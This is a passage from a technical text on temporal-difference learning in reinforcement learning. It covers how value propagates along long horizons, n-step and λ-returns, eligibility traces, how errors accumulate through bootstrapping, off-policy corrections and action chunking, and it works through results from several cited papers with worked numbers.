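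Arjona-Medina and colleagues make an exception for a fixed learning rate and a learner that always follows the same states, where they describe TD as only "superquadratic". They say their own result covers random paths, but their proof doesn't use the randomness. Random paths could cause exponential delays by making visits to the important states exponentially rare, but that is an exploration problem, and it would slow Monte Carlo learning too. They also mention the 1/i learning rate, for which TD really is exponentially slow, as the corridor confirms.

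Their experiments check this separately with a task called The Choice, in which only the first action matters. The learner then moves at random between states, some of which add to a final reward, and all reward comes at the end without discounting. One of the two first actions carries a bonus, which the learner has to detect despite the noise from the random moves. The table gives the mean number of episodes, over 100 trials, before the learner reliably chose the better action.

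| Delay | Q-learning | Monte Carlo | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,141 | 10,921 | 3,520 |
| 15 | 115,352 | 17,103 | 3,062 |
| 20 | 171,572 | 22,911 | 3,814 |
| 25 | 234,912 | 39,772 | 4,112 |
| 30 | 305,894 | 41,922 | 3,667 |
| 35 | 383,422 | 50,464 | 3,850 |

At a delay of 40, Q-learning took 466,531 episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues present the experiment as support for their theorem, but the learning time grew more slowly than exponentially. Exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor for every ten steps of delay, whereas the factor fell from 2.6 between delays of 10 and 20 to 1.8 between 20 and 30 and 1.5 between 30 and 40. If it had stayed at 2.6, learning at a delay of 40 would have taken about 1.15 million episodes. A power law fits much better, with learning time growing roughly as the delay to the power 1.4. Longer delays also make episodes longer, so the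 number of single updates grows as the delay to a power nearer 2.4.

This comparison is limited because the delays cover only a fourfold range, and growth could be faster beyond it. The Q-learning also used eligibility traces, which pass part of each TD error back to earlier states, so it was not purely one-step. Still, a second task, Trace-Back, gave similar results. Q-learning with traces took about 44,000 episodes at a delay of 10 and 187,000 at a delay of 20, so doubling the delay multiplied the number of episodes by a little over four.

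Slow value propagation still matters in practice. At a delay of 35 in The Choice, Q-learning needed about 100 times as many episodes as RUDDER, whose learning time hardly changed with the delay.

### Short-sighted behaviour on the way to a long horizon

Trace-Back also shows how a learner behaves before the value of a late reward reaches an earlier action. On the second move, the best action gives an immediate reward of −50 and leads to a reward of 150 at the end of the episode. The alternatives give 50 immediately and nothing later. The discount factor is 1, so the objective gives the late reward full weight from the first episode. But the learner picks up the immediate rewards almost at once, so early in training it rates the best action about 100 below the others, when it should eventually rate it 50 above them. Until its estimate for the best action overtakes the others, the learner prefers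 the immediate 50, just as it would if γ were 0.

The learner's preference in the corridor can change suddenly. Suppose that at d = 50 it can either leave at once for a reward of 0.3 or carry on towards the exit, which is worth 0.61 at γ = 0.99. Suppose also that its data keep coming from episodes that run the full length of the corridor, whatever it currently prefers. With α = 0.1, its estimate for carrying on is about 0.03 after 400 episodes and 0.55 after 600. It therefore prefers the small reward for roughly the first 500 episodes and then switches, even though the reward, the discount factor and the data have not changed.

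If the learner had to gather its own data, its early preference would also slow the learning. The learner would usually leave at once and see the rest of the corridor only when it explored. If it explored the corridor in one episode out of ten, its preference would switch after about 5,000 episodes.

This makes behaviour during training a poor guide to the objective horizon. A second learner with γ = 0.9 would value carrying on at only 0.005, so it would prefer the small reward however long it trained. After 400 episodes, both learners choose the small reward. Someone who stopped training then, or after 4,000 episodes at a learning rate of 0.01, could easily conclude that the γ = 0.99 learner was short-sighted. Yet one backward pass over a single stored episode, at a learning rate of 1, would change its choice.

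## n-step returns, TD(λ) and eligibility traces

Replaying or reordering one-step updates spreads value faster, but each update still covers a single step. A learner can instead include more observed rewards in each target.

### Longer targets

The n-step return is the target with n observed rewards:

Gₙ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

If the episode ends within n steps, Gₙ is simply the observed return.

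The λ-return is a weighted average of all the n-step returns:

G^λ = (1−λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

TD(λ) averages n-step returns of different lengths, weighting them by a number λ from 0 to 1. Each return has λ times the weight of the return one step shorter, and multiplying by 1−λ makes the weights add up to 1. At λ = 0.9, the average length is 10 steps.

Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than some amount ε, and that the policy being evaluated chose the actions. The observed rewards are then right on average, so the only wrong part of the average n-step target is γⁿV(sₙ), and it is wrong by at most γⁿε. An update that replaced every estimate with its average target would therefore multiply the largest error by at most γⁿ. For the λ-return, the factor is the matching average of γ, γ², γ³ and so on:

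(1−λ)(γ + λγ² + λ²γ³ + …) = γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ)

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.99 for one-step targets, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 for n = 10, and 0.099/0.109 ≈ 0.908 for λ = 0.9. Halving the largest error takes at most 69 updates with one-step targets, 7 with n = 10, and 8 with λ = 0.9.

In the corridor, the effect of n = 10 is easy to work out. The last ten states are within ten steps of the exit, so their targets are whole returns. Every other state bootstraps from the state ten places nearer the exit. In the coin-toss version, one head now carries the value ten states instead of one, so

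Vₜ(d) = γᵈ · P(Binomial(t, α) ≥ ⌊d/10⌋ + 1)

where ⌊d/10⌋ is d/10 rounded down. The state at d = 50 needs 6 heads instead of 51. With a learning rate of 1, its estimate is correct after 6 episodes. Sharing one estimate within each block of ten states was as fast but gave too high a value, whereas the ten-step target discounts once for every step.

With the λ-return, each coin flip that lands heads carries the value a random number of states, on average 1/(1−λ). The fraction of the true value present after t episodes is the probability that Binomial(t, α) exceeds Binomial(d, 1−λ). The table compares the targets at α = 0.1.

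| Target | Episodes until half the value is present at d = 50 | Fraction present after 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 507 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| n = 5 | 107 | 0.42 |
| n = 10 | 57 | 0.94 |
| λ = 0.9 | about 55 | 0.89 |
| n = 25 | 27 | 0.998 |
| Whole return | 7 | 0.99997 |

The λ-return with λ = 0.9 reaches the halfway point at about the same time as the ten-step return, but it starts earlier and finishes later. It carries about 0.05% of the value to d = 50 in the first episode, while the ten-step return carries none there until the sixth.

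Nothing in this table counts against the longest target, because the corridor has no randomness.

### Eligibility traces

As defined above, the λ-return depends on rewards the learner hasn't seen yet, so the learner would have to wait for the end of the episode to compute it. TD(λ) avoids the wait by keeping a number for each state, called its eligibility trace. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe the idea as "a short-term, fading memory" of the states the learner has visited. All traces start at 0, and at each step the learner does three things:

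1. It computes the ordinary one-step TD error δ.
2. It multiplies every trace by γλ, then adds 1 to the trace of the state it is leaving.
3. It changes every state's estimate by α × δ × that state's trace.

With eligibility traces, the TD error at one step changes the value estimates of all the states that led up to it, with the largest changes to the most recent ones. When λ = 0, only the state just left has a nonzero trace, so the method is TD(0).

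It isn't obvious that this has anything to do with averaging n-step returns. An episode of three steps is enough to show the connection. Let the learner pass through A, B and C before the episode ends, with TD errors δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, and suppose it saves up its changes and applies them at the end, so that the estimates stand still in the meantime. Then

δ₁ + γδ₂ = r₁ + γV(B) − V(A) + γ[r₂ + γV(C) − V(B)] = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(C) − V(A)

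V(B) cancels, and the result is G₂ − V(A). The same cancellation works for the other lengths:

G₁ − V(A) = δ₁

G₂ − V(A) = δ₁ + γδ₂

G₃ − V(A) = δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃

In the λ-return, G₁ has weight 1−λ and G₂ has weight (1−λ)λ. G₃ gets all the remaining weight, λ², because every longer return is the same as G₃. Now collect the weight on each TD error. δ₁ appears in all three returns, whose weights add up to 1. δ₂ appears in G₂ and G₃, whose weights add up to λ. δ₃ appears only in G₃. Therefore

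G^λ − V(A) = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃

A's trace is 1 at the first step, γλ at the second and (γλ)² at the third, so TD(λ) computes exactly this sum. The same argument applies to B and C, with fewer terms.

This numerical check uses γ = 1, λ = 0.5, a single reward of 1 at the end, and old estimates of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C.

| | TD error | Trace of A | Trace of B | Trace of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
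| Step 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of error × trace | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| λ-return minus old estimate | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If a state recurs within an episode, TD(λ) matches the λ-return updates only when all the changes are computed from the same old estimate and added up, and the sum can badly overshoot the target. *Effective Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning for Non-Linear Function Approximation* (Van Seijen, 2016) gives an example with one state, where the learner stays for T steps and then receives a reward of 1. With λ = 1, the trace grows to T, so the final TD error moves the estimate by αT times its distance from the target. For α = 0.2 and T = 10, that is twice the distance, so an estimate that started at 0 lands on 2. Ten λ-return updates, each starting from the result of the last, would cover 1 − 0.8¹⁰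 of the distance, or about 89%. The two procedures agree as α shrinks towards 0. Van Seijen thinks this overshooting is a main reason why TD(λ) often diverges with neural networks, whose features tend to stay active for many steps in a row.

Traces also credit only the path the learner actually took. On van Hasselt and colleagues' grid, TD(0) updated one corner after the first reward, while TD(λ) updated the whole path of that episode. Their extension, expected traces, also updated the paths of the four earlier episodes, which had ended without reward. It replaces the trace with a learned average of past traces at the current state. TD(0) does something similar for the future, replacing the rest of the episode with an average of what usually follows. If the states are Markov, expected traces give the same expected update as TD(λ), with variance that is never higher. When linear features can't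 represent the values exactly, though, replacing the trace entirely generally leads to TD(0)'s estimates, losing the tighter error guarantee of a high λ.

### Bias against noise

A longer target relies less on estimates that may be wrong, but it usually contains more randomness. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put this trade-off into a formula. Their learner works in phases. In each phase it collects m fresh trajectories from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of its m targets. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1−p the largest error Δ satisfies

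Δ_new ≤ (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) · √(3 log(n/p)/m) + γⁿΔ_old

The error after an n-step update has two sources. One is the noise in the n averaged rewards, which grows with n. The other is the old error, which is multiplied by γⁿ. In TD(λ), the old error is multiplied by γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ) instead.

With the values Kearns and Singh used for their plots (γ = 0.9, m = 3,000, p = 0.1 and a starting error of 1), the bound is as follows.

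| n | Factor on the old error | Bound after one phase | Bound in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The 25-step target has the lowest bound at first and the highest in the end. From the tenth phase on, the bound for one-step targets is lower than the bound for ten-step targets. This suggests starting with a large n and reducing it as the estimates improve, and the bound for such a schedule is lower than for any fixed n.

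These are upper bounds, and the long-run differences between the rows come entirely from the log n under the square root. The log n appears because the proof requires all n reward averages to be accurate at once, whatever the actual rewards are. But in simulations on a five-state ring, larger n also converged faster but to a worse final error.

The λ-return handles this trade-off better than a single n-step return. Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, compared targets with the same worst-case error factor. For example, at γ = 0.99, a λ-return with λ = 0.904 has the same factor as a ten-step return. Assuming that all TD errors have the same variance and that every pair is equally correlated, they showed that any average of n-step returns, including the λ-return, has lower variance than the single n-step return with the same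 factor, unless the TD errors are perfectly correlated.

A ten-step return adds up ten TD errors with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The matching λ-return in the trace calculation has the same total weight, about 9.56, but spreads it over more errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller when the total is spread out. That sum is about 9.2 for the ten-step return and 5.0 for the λ-return, so the λ-return's variance is 45% lower.

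Daley and colleagues tested this on a random walk over 19 states, comparing n-step returns for n = 2, 3, 5 and 10 with λ-returns of the same average length. At small learning rates, which average out the noise, both did about equally well. At large learning rates, the error of the n-step returns rose sharply, and in all four pairs the best λ-return result had lower error than the best n-step result. In experiments with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, learning was significantly faster with λ-returns in seven of nine comparisons.

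Their paper also gives a counterexample to the rule that longer targets are noisier. If every reward is 0 and the initial value estimates are random numbers, full returns have no variance, while one-step targets can vary with the next state the learner reaches.

### When short targets make better use of data

Long targets propagate value faster, but short targets can make better use of the data. In the earlier eight-episode example with states A and B, the estimate for A could draw on seven episodes that never visited A. Cheikhi and Russo (2023) quantified this advantage in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* by comparing tabular Monte Carlo learning with tabular one-step TD, run to convergence on a fixed set of episodes. Running TD to convergence removes the effect of propagation speed, so the comparison measures only how well each method uses the data.

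With enough data, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's for a starting state s equals a weighted average over the states that can come later. The average is of the fraction of all visits to each later state that came after a visit to s, with more weight on states that often follow s and those where the next step is most uncertain. If the frequencies in the eight episodes were the true probabilities, the ratio for A would be 1/8, since one in eight visits to B came through A. In the corridor, every episode follows the same path from state 1, so the ratio for state 1 is 1 and TD has no advantage over Monte Carlo.

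Cheikhi and Russo's main example is a company that tests 100 versions of a webpage. Some visitors click through to a shared checkout page, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo learning estimates each version's value from its own few sales. TD multiplies each version's click rate by a purchase rate estimated from everyone who reached the checkout.

TD's advantage over Monte Carlo is even larger for differences between values, which a learner needs to choose between actions. In a simulated problem with 120 steps and five states at each step, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the values, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two of them. Once two paths reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels out of the difference. Monte Carlo adds up separate noise for each path until the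 episode ends. Its error for a difference therefore grows with the length of the episode, while TD's has a bound that grows only with the crossing time, roughly the expected number of steps before one path reaches a state that the other has visited.

TD's advantage depends on the state containing everything relevant. If the page a visitor saw affects whether they buy once they reach the checkout, TD's estimates are biased. The company could remove this bias by treating "checkout after version 37" as a separate state, but then no two versions would share a state and TD would lose its advantage.

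So which n or λ is best? No general theory settles it. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, survey a method that gives error bounds after any finite number of updates, with n and λ as explicit quantities. At a constant learning rate α, the mean squared error after k updates is at most

C₁(1 − cα)ᵏ + C₂α/c

If each update covers every state, c is at most 1 minus the worst-case error factor. At γ = 0.99, this limit rises from 0.01 for n = 1 to about 0.096 for n = 10. A larger c makes the initial error fade faster and reduces the leftover error, C₂α/c, but C₂ depends on the size of the random targets, which can grow with n. Chen and Maguluri stress that such upper bounds can't show which setting is better. That would require matching lower bounds, and they consider the efficiency of bootstrapping an open problem.

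### The objective stays the same

Eligibility traces shrink by a factor of γλ at every step, but λ does not discount rewards in the values a table finally learns. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the factor is 0.891, which corresponds to a horizon of about 9 steps, and a TD error reaches a state visited 100 steps earlier with a weight of only 0.00001. In a fully trained table, a reward 100 steps away still counts with its full discounted weight of 0.37, whatever λ is. Nearly all of that weight arrives through bootstrapping, over many episodes.

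Increasing n or λ lets distant rewards affect value estimates after fewer updates, but it does not lengthen the objective's horizon, which γ sets. At γ = 0, every n-step return and every λ-return equals the next reward.

### When the learner cannot see the whole state

This independence from λ fails when the learner sees only part of the state. Suppose that γ = 1, half of all episodes start in X and end with a reward of 1, and the other half start in Y and end with 0. Both pass through a middle state that looks the same to the learner, so it can keep only one estimate for that state, 0.5. One-step targets give both X and Y a value of 0.5, while whole returns give the correct values of 1 and 0. The λ-return from X is (1−λ) × 0.5 + λ × 1, so at λ = 0.9 the value of X settles at 0.95 and, by the same calculation, that of Y at 0.05, and more training doesn't remove the remaining error.

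λ also changes which states a reward's value reaches. If the reward after X increases by one unit, the value of X should rise by 1 and the value of Y should stay the same. At λ = 0, both values rise by 0.5 instead.

In this example the error falls linearly as λ rises. When the learner also adjusts its policy, the dependence on λ can be much more abrupt. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, August 2026) solves one such case exactly. The learner observes a single quantity v and receives a penalty for v² and for the square of the push it applies to v. A second quantity, which the learner never observes, also pushes v, and these disturbances persist for about 20 steps. The policy pushes v back towards zero with a strength k. A critic, a learned value function used to train the policy, estimates future penalties as a quadratic function of v.

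The best k is 1.65, where the cost is only 10.4% above that of the best possible controller. But with one-step targets, the average update does not reach zero until k = 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best k. The hidden disturbance keeps pushing v away from zero about as fast as the policy brings it back, so large values of v last longer than the policy alone would explain. A quadratic function of v can fit this persistence only by curving too steeply. At the best k, the critic's curvature is 16.7 instead of the correct 1.11. The critic therefore greatly overestimates the cost of deviations in v, and training makes the policy correct them much too strongly.

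Longer targets include more of the costs that actually follow, and leave less to the critic.

| λ | Cost above that of the best k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.97 | 30% |
| 0.9854 | about 17% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% |

The excess barely changes as λ rises to 0.95, a common setting in practice, and almost all of it disappears between 0.95 and 0.99. The discount factor is 0.9975 in every row, so the effective horizon is 400 steps.

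The excess drops when the λ-return becomes long compared with the disturbance. At λ = 0.95, the λ-return covers about 19 steps of observed costs on average, roughly the duration of one disturbance. At λ = 0.9854, where half the excess is gone, it covers about 59. Over a range of disturbance lengths and step sizes, the excess halved when the λ-return covered 1.9 to 3.4 times the disturbance's duration. Halving that duration cuts the excess at λ = 0.97 from 29.6% to 3.9%, so whether a given λ is high enough depends on how long disturbances last in the environment.

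These figures describe where the average update settles, but they don't prove that a learner gets there. Gözel also trained neural networks on the problem with PPO for ten million steps, with five runs per setting. In PPO, λ affects the policy's update as well as the critic's. The median cost was 0.234 at λ = 0.99 and 0.318 at λ = 0.9, compared with 0.220 for the best k. At λ = 0.95, the pull away from the best k is so weak that ten million steps were too few to show where the runs would end up.

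Giving the networks the last 32 observations made little difference, though these contain enough information to estimate the hidden quantity. They still did badly at λ = 0.9 and well at λ = 0.99. The finding that past observations made little difference is less certain than the effect of λ, because an earlier implementation with shorter training did find good policies at λ = 0.9 when it had them. Gözel did not test recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step.

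## How errors build up along a chain of bootstrapped estimates

A learner that sees the whole state can still have inaccurate long-range values. Bootstrapping carries errors back along with value, and each update can add a small error of its own.

### Adding up the residuals

Suppose a fixed policy moves through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_H without any randomness. The learner knows the value at the end, and γ = 1. Let Qₜ be the learner's estimate at step t, Qₜ^π the true value and rₜ the reward. The residual is the estimate minus its one-step target, which is the TD error with its sign reversed:

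eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, Qₜ^π = rₜ + Qₜ₊₁^π. If εₜ is the error in the estimate, Qₜ − Qₜ^π, then subtracting one equation from the other gives eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁. The error at each step is therefore its own residual plus the error at the next step. Repeating this up to the end of the chain, where the error is 0, gives

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to explain how the error in value can be large even when the training loss is small. The identity holds for any estimates at any point in training. The loss is the average squared residual, so at a loss of 0.01 a typical residual is 0.1. If the residuals average zero and are nearly uncorrelated, their variances add, and the typical error at the start of an H-step chain is about √(H × loss). At the same loss, a chain of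 10,000 steps gives a typical error of about √100, or 10.

The same loss is compatible with much larger and much smaller errors. If every residual is +0.1, the error at the start is 1,000, but if the residuals alternate in sign, they cancel. Residuals of the same sign are easy to produce. For example, if every step has a reward of −1 and every estimate is 10% too close to zero, a state k steps from the end has an estimate of −0.9k instead of −k, and every residual is exactly 0.1. A worst-case analysis has to allow for residuals that all share a sign, and the bound in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) is the number of chained bootstraps times the largest error one can add.

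With γ below 1, the identity weights each later residual by a further factor of γ, which limits the total error. For uncorrelated residuals of size 0.1, the typical error is at most 0.71 at γ = 0.99 and 7.1 at γ = 0.9999. If the residuals all have the same sign, these limits rise to 10 and 1,000. A longer effective horizon therefore raises the limit on the accumulated error. A fully trained table has zero residuals, so no error accumulates. Neural networks usually have nonzero residuals because they approximate, training stops early, and their targets come from a delayed copy of the critic.

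An error of 10 affects a choice between two actions only if it differs between them. If the actions lead to separate routes of 10,000 steps, the difference between their estimates has a typical error of about 14, so the learner can't reliably tell which route is five steps shorter. If the routes meet again after 100 steps, the typical error in the difference is only 1.4, because errors in the estimates the routes share cancel out.

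A long-horizon objective sets how much distant rewards count, but it doesn't make the learned values accurate at that range, and the training loss can't show whether they are. A more direct check, which measures ε itself, is to run the policy many times from a state and compare the average return with the estimate.

### Combination locks and a billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested this on a task called combination-lock. The states form a line, and in each state one action moves the learner forward one state while the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the learner reaches the end. The experiment compared DQN with one-step targets to DQN with 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The data covered the states evenly, and both versions had the same correct values to learn.

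The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and its success fell faster as the lock got longer. Its errors were larger at steps farther from the end of an episode. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the delayed critic helped little or not at all.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 512 to 4,096 states. The one-step error grew about a thousandfold while the lock became eight times longer. With residuals of a fixed size, the residual-sum identity would give growth by a factor of 2.8 if they were uncorrelated and 8 if they had the same sign, so the residuals themselves must have grown. Slow propagation is a likely reason. A state has a residual of 1 while its estimate and the next state's are both still 0. Because the number of updates was fixed at a million, more states would remain in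 that condition on a longer lock. Some of the apparent accumulation may simply reflect value that has not yet propagated along the chain.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* also used four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion stored transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. A humanoid crosses a large maze in one task, and a robot arm solves a button puzzle in two others and rearranges cubes in the last. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and their success often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. Networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this. Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets, while keeping the networks and the rest of the training objective the same, raised success substantially on many of the tasks.

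Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, give success rates (in percent) on the same four tasks with a billion transitions:

| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Monte Carlo | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 |
| Button puzzle, 4×5 | 19 | 92 | 47 | 90 |
| Button puzzle, 4×6 | 13 | 53 | 37 | 55 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

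*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* proposed SHARSA, which combines multi-step values with a policy that works through subgoals. Of these four methods, only SHARSA made any progress on the cube tasks. Learning accurate values is therefore not the only difficulty in long tasks, and the cube results are weak evidence about error accumulation.

### Long targets on another policy's data

Longer targets accumulate less error. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that a step-by-step recursion adds a residual at every step, while a sum of observed rewards contains no learned estimates. But the observed rewards depend on the actions in the data, which in off-policy learning may be worse than those of the policy being evaluated. This adds bias to the noise that long targets already have on-policy.

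To find the size of this bias, define the advantage A(s, a) as Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which an action is better than what the policy would usually do. With γ = 1 and no randomness in the transitions, a two-step target with a correct estimate at the end is

r₀ + r₁ + V(s₂) = r₀ + V(s₁) + A(s₁, a₁) = Q(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁)

The target should equal Q(s₀, a₀), so it is wrong by the advantage of the second action. Each further logged action adds its own advantage to the error. The first action adds no bias, however bad it was, because the learner is trying to estimate its value.

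If the policy being evaluated is close to optimal, these advantages are zero or negative, so they don't cancel and more data doesn't remove them. Call the average size of a negative advantage the shortfall. Xu and colleagues combine it with the residuals into one approximate formula:

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × loss + [(1 − 1/n) × H × average shortfall]²

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the bias approaches H times the average shortfall. For a chain of 10,000 steps and a loss of 0.01 at every n, the formula gives these errors:

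| Average shortfall per logged action | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90 | 99 |

If each step gives a reward of −1, a shortfall of 0.001 means one logged action in a thousand wastes a step. At that level, long targets already bring almost no benefit.

Xu and colleagues tested the bias by replacing some of the later actions in their lock data with wrong ones. The 64-step version failed at every level of corruption, even the lowest, where each action had a 0.2% chance of being wrong and 88% of the 64-step sequences contained no mistake. The corruption did not affect one-step targets. The lock is a harsh test, though, because a wrong action halfway along a 4,096-state lock sets the agent back about 2,000 steps, so even a 0.2% error rate means an average loss of about 4 steps per action.

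Real data mix good and bad stretches, so a single n may not suit all of them. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, illustrate this with a 4×4 grid and two logged paths, neither optimal. The best route begins on one path and switches to the other before the first reaches a penalty. Three-step targets include the penalty, so they give a negative value to a square on the best route. Their method learns the reward collected between pairs of states, then builds each target from whichever later state and number of steps give the highest total. When transitions are random, these targets can be too optimistic, because the method may pick a state that the learner reaches only by luck.

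### Importance ratios and gates

The classical remedy is to weight each logged action by an importance ratio, π(a|s)/μ(a|s). This is the action's probability under the policy being evaluated, π, divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data, μ. For a sequence of actions, the ratios multiply. The weighted estimate is right on average, but it can be extremely noisy. Suppose μ chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and π always takes the same one. Each ratio is then 2 or 0, and after ten steps the product is 1,024 in one case out of 1,024 and 0 in all the others.

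Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits the noise by capping each ratio at 1. Methods of this kind compute their targets backward along a logged sequence:

Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γc[Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

The first two terms are the one-step target, and the bracket is the correction that the rest of the sequence adds to the current estimate. The number c, from 0 to 1, sets how much of that correction reaches the earlier step, and c = 0 gives the one-step target. If the estimates are correct, the bracket averages zero for any c, so the correction doesn't change them on average. When the values are stored in a table, repeated updates converge to the correct values as long as c never exceeds the importance ratio.

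Many recent robot policies generate actions by gradually transforming random noise, which makes it easy to sample an action but hard to calculate its probability. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with a gate. They draw N actions from a model of the data-gathering policy and set c to 1 if the critic rates the logged action at least as highly as the best of them, and to 0 otherwise.

The gate is a limiting case of the capped ratio. If π multiplies each action's probability under μ by exp(τQ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, then μ cancels and the ratio becomes exp(τQ) divided by its average over actions drawn from μ. As τ grows, π concentrates on the best available action, and the capped ratio, calculated from N samples, becomes the gate's comparison. The gate relies on the critic's own ranking, so if the critic overrates a bad logged action, the target will continue through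 it.

On the corrupted locks, the gated method had lower error than both one-step and 64-step TD at every length. On six robot tasks, it reached an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best of three ordinary TD baselines, which used 8-step targets. All methods used the same number of targets per update. The baseline that differed from the gated method only in lacking the gate had the lowest average of the three. On eight longer tasks, a version for sequences of actions reached 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets, though with a single run per task.

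Of the gated targets, 77% had one step, 17% had two and 6% had three or more, and none used more than six of the sixteen steps available. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method works by choosing which targets to extend, since it doesn't extend them far. The lengths alone don't establish this. With N = 4, a logged action no better or worse than the samples would pass the gate a fifth of the time, and a gate that opened at random at that rate would give about 80% one-step targets, 16% two-step targets and 4% longer ones. Testing such a gate would show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of actions and how much from keeping targets short.

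### Using logged sequences as bounds

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep the one-step target and use longer logged sequences only as bounds. Following some logged actions for k steps and then acting optimally can't beat, on average, acting optimally straight after the first action:

Q\*(s₀, a₀) ≥ E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q\*(sₖ, a)]

One penalty raises an estimate that is below its k-step target. If the logged actions were poor, the target is low and the estimate already exceeds it, so the penalty does nothing, whereas ordinary k-step learning would pull the estimate down. A second penalty lowers a later estimate when it implies that following the logged actions would beat the best choice at an earlier state.

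On a humanoid maze that takes thousands of steps, one-step TD never succeeded. Four-step targets succeeded 38.4% of the time and 64-step targets 6.1%, while applying the bounds to 64-step sequences raised success to 75.7%. Rewards in this task are never positive, yet in 14 of 15 one-step runs the average estimate rose above zero and later exceeded 900. These runs diverged, so the 0% success rate of one-step TD doesn't measure the gradual accumulation of error described above. With the penalties, the estimates stayed in the possible range.

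The inequality holds on average, but the penalties apply to individual sequences, so a lucky sequence can push an estimate too high. When Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the actions, their method still did at least as well as one-step TD at every noise level they tried.

### Action chunking

Action chunking also avoids the off-policy bias. The critic estimates the value of a whole sequence of h actions, and its target includes the h rewards that followed. The logged actions that produced those rewards are the ones the critic is evaluating, so they add no bias.

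*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) describes the gain as a reduction in the error factor from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γʰ). At γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5. This applies when the errors all have the same sign. For independent noise, the paper's theorem bounds the squared error by σ²/(1−γ²), where σ² is the noise added per update. Replacing γ with γʰ in this bound reduces the typical error by a factor of about 3.

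However, a policy that chooses chunks commits to h actions before it observes their effects. The choice also gets harder because the policy has to pick more numbers at once. An eight-step chunk is 40 numbers for a robot arm with five controls and 168 for a humanoid with 21. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a method that chose eight-step chunks solved two of the arm tasks almost perfectly but scored 0% on both humanoid mazes.

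Song and colleagues train a chunked critic to guide a one-step critic. An extra term in the one-step critic's loss pulls its estimates towards the chunked ones, and the policy still chooses one action at a time using the one-step critic. On six groups of robot-arm tasks, average success was 38% with one-step learning, 57% with chunks and 76% with the guided critic. On three groups of navigation tasks, the corresponding averages were 49%, 8% and 35%. Song and colleagues attribute the poor navigation results to the chunked critic, whose estimates were unreliable on those tasks and introduced errors into the one-step critic.

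### Divide and conquer

Even with n-step targets, the number of bootstraps grows in proportion to the horizon. For tasks that consist of reaching a goal as quickly as possible, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, proposed combining estimates for two halves of a route. If transitions are deterministic and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the value of a goal d steps away can be written γᵈ, and values multiply along a route:

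V(s, g) = max V(s, w) × V(w, g), with the maximum over intermediate states w

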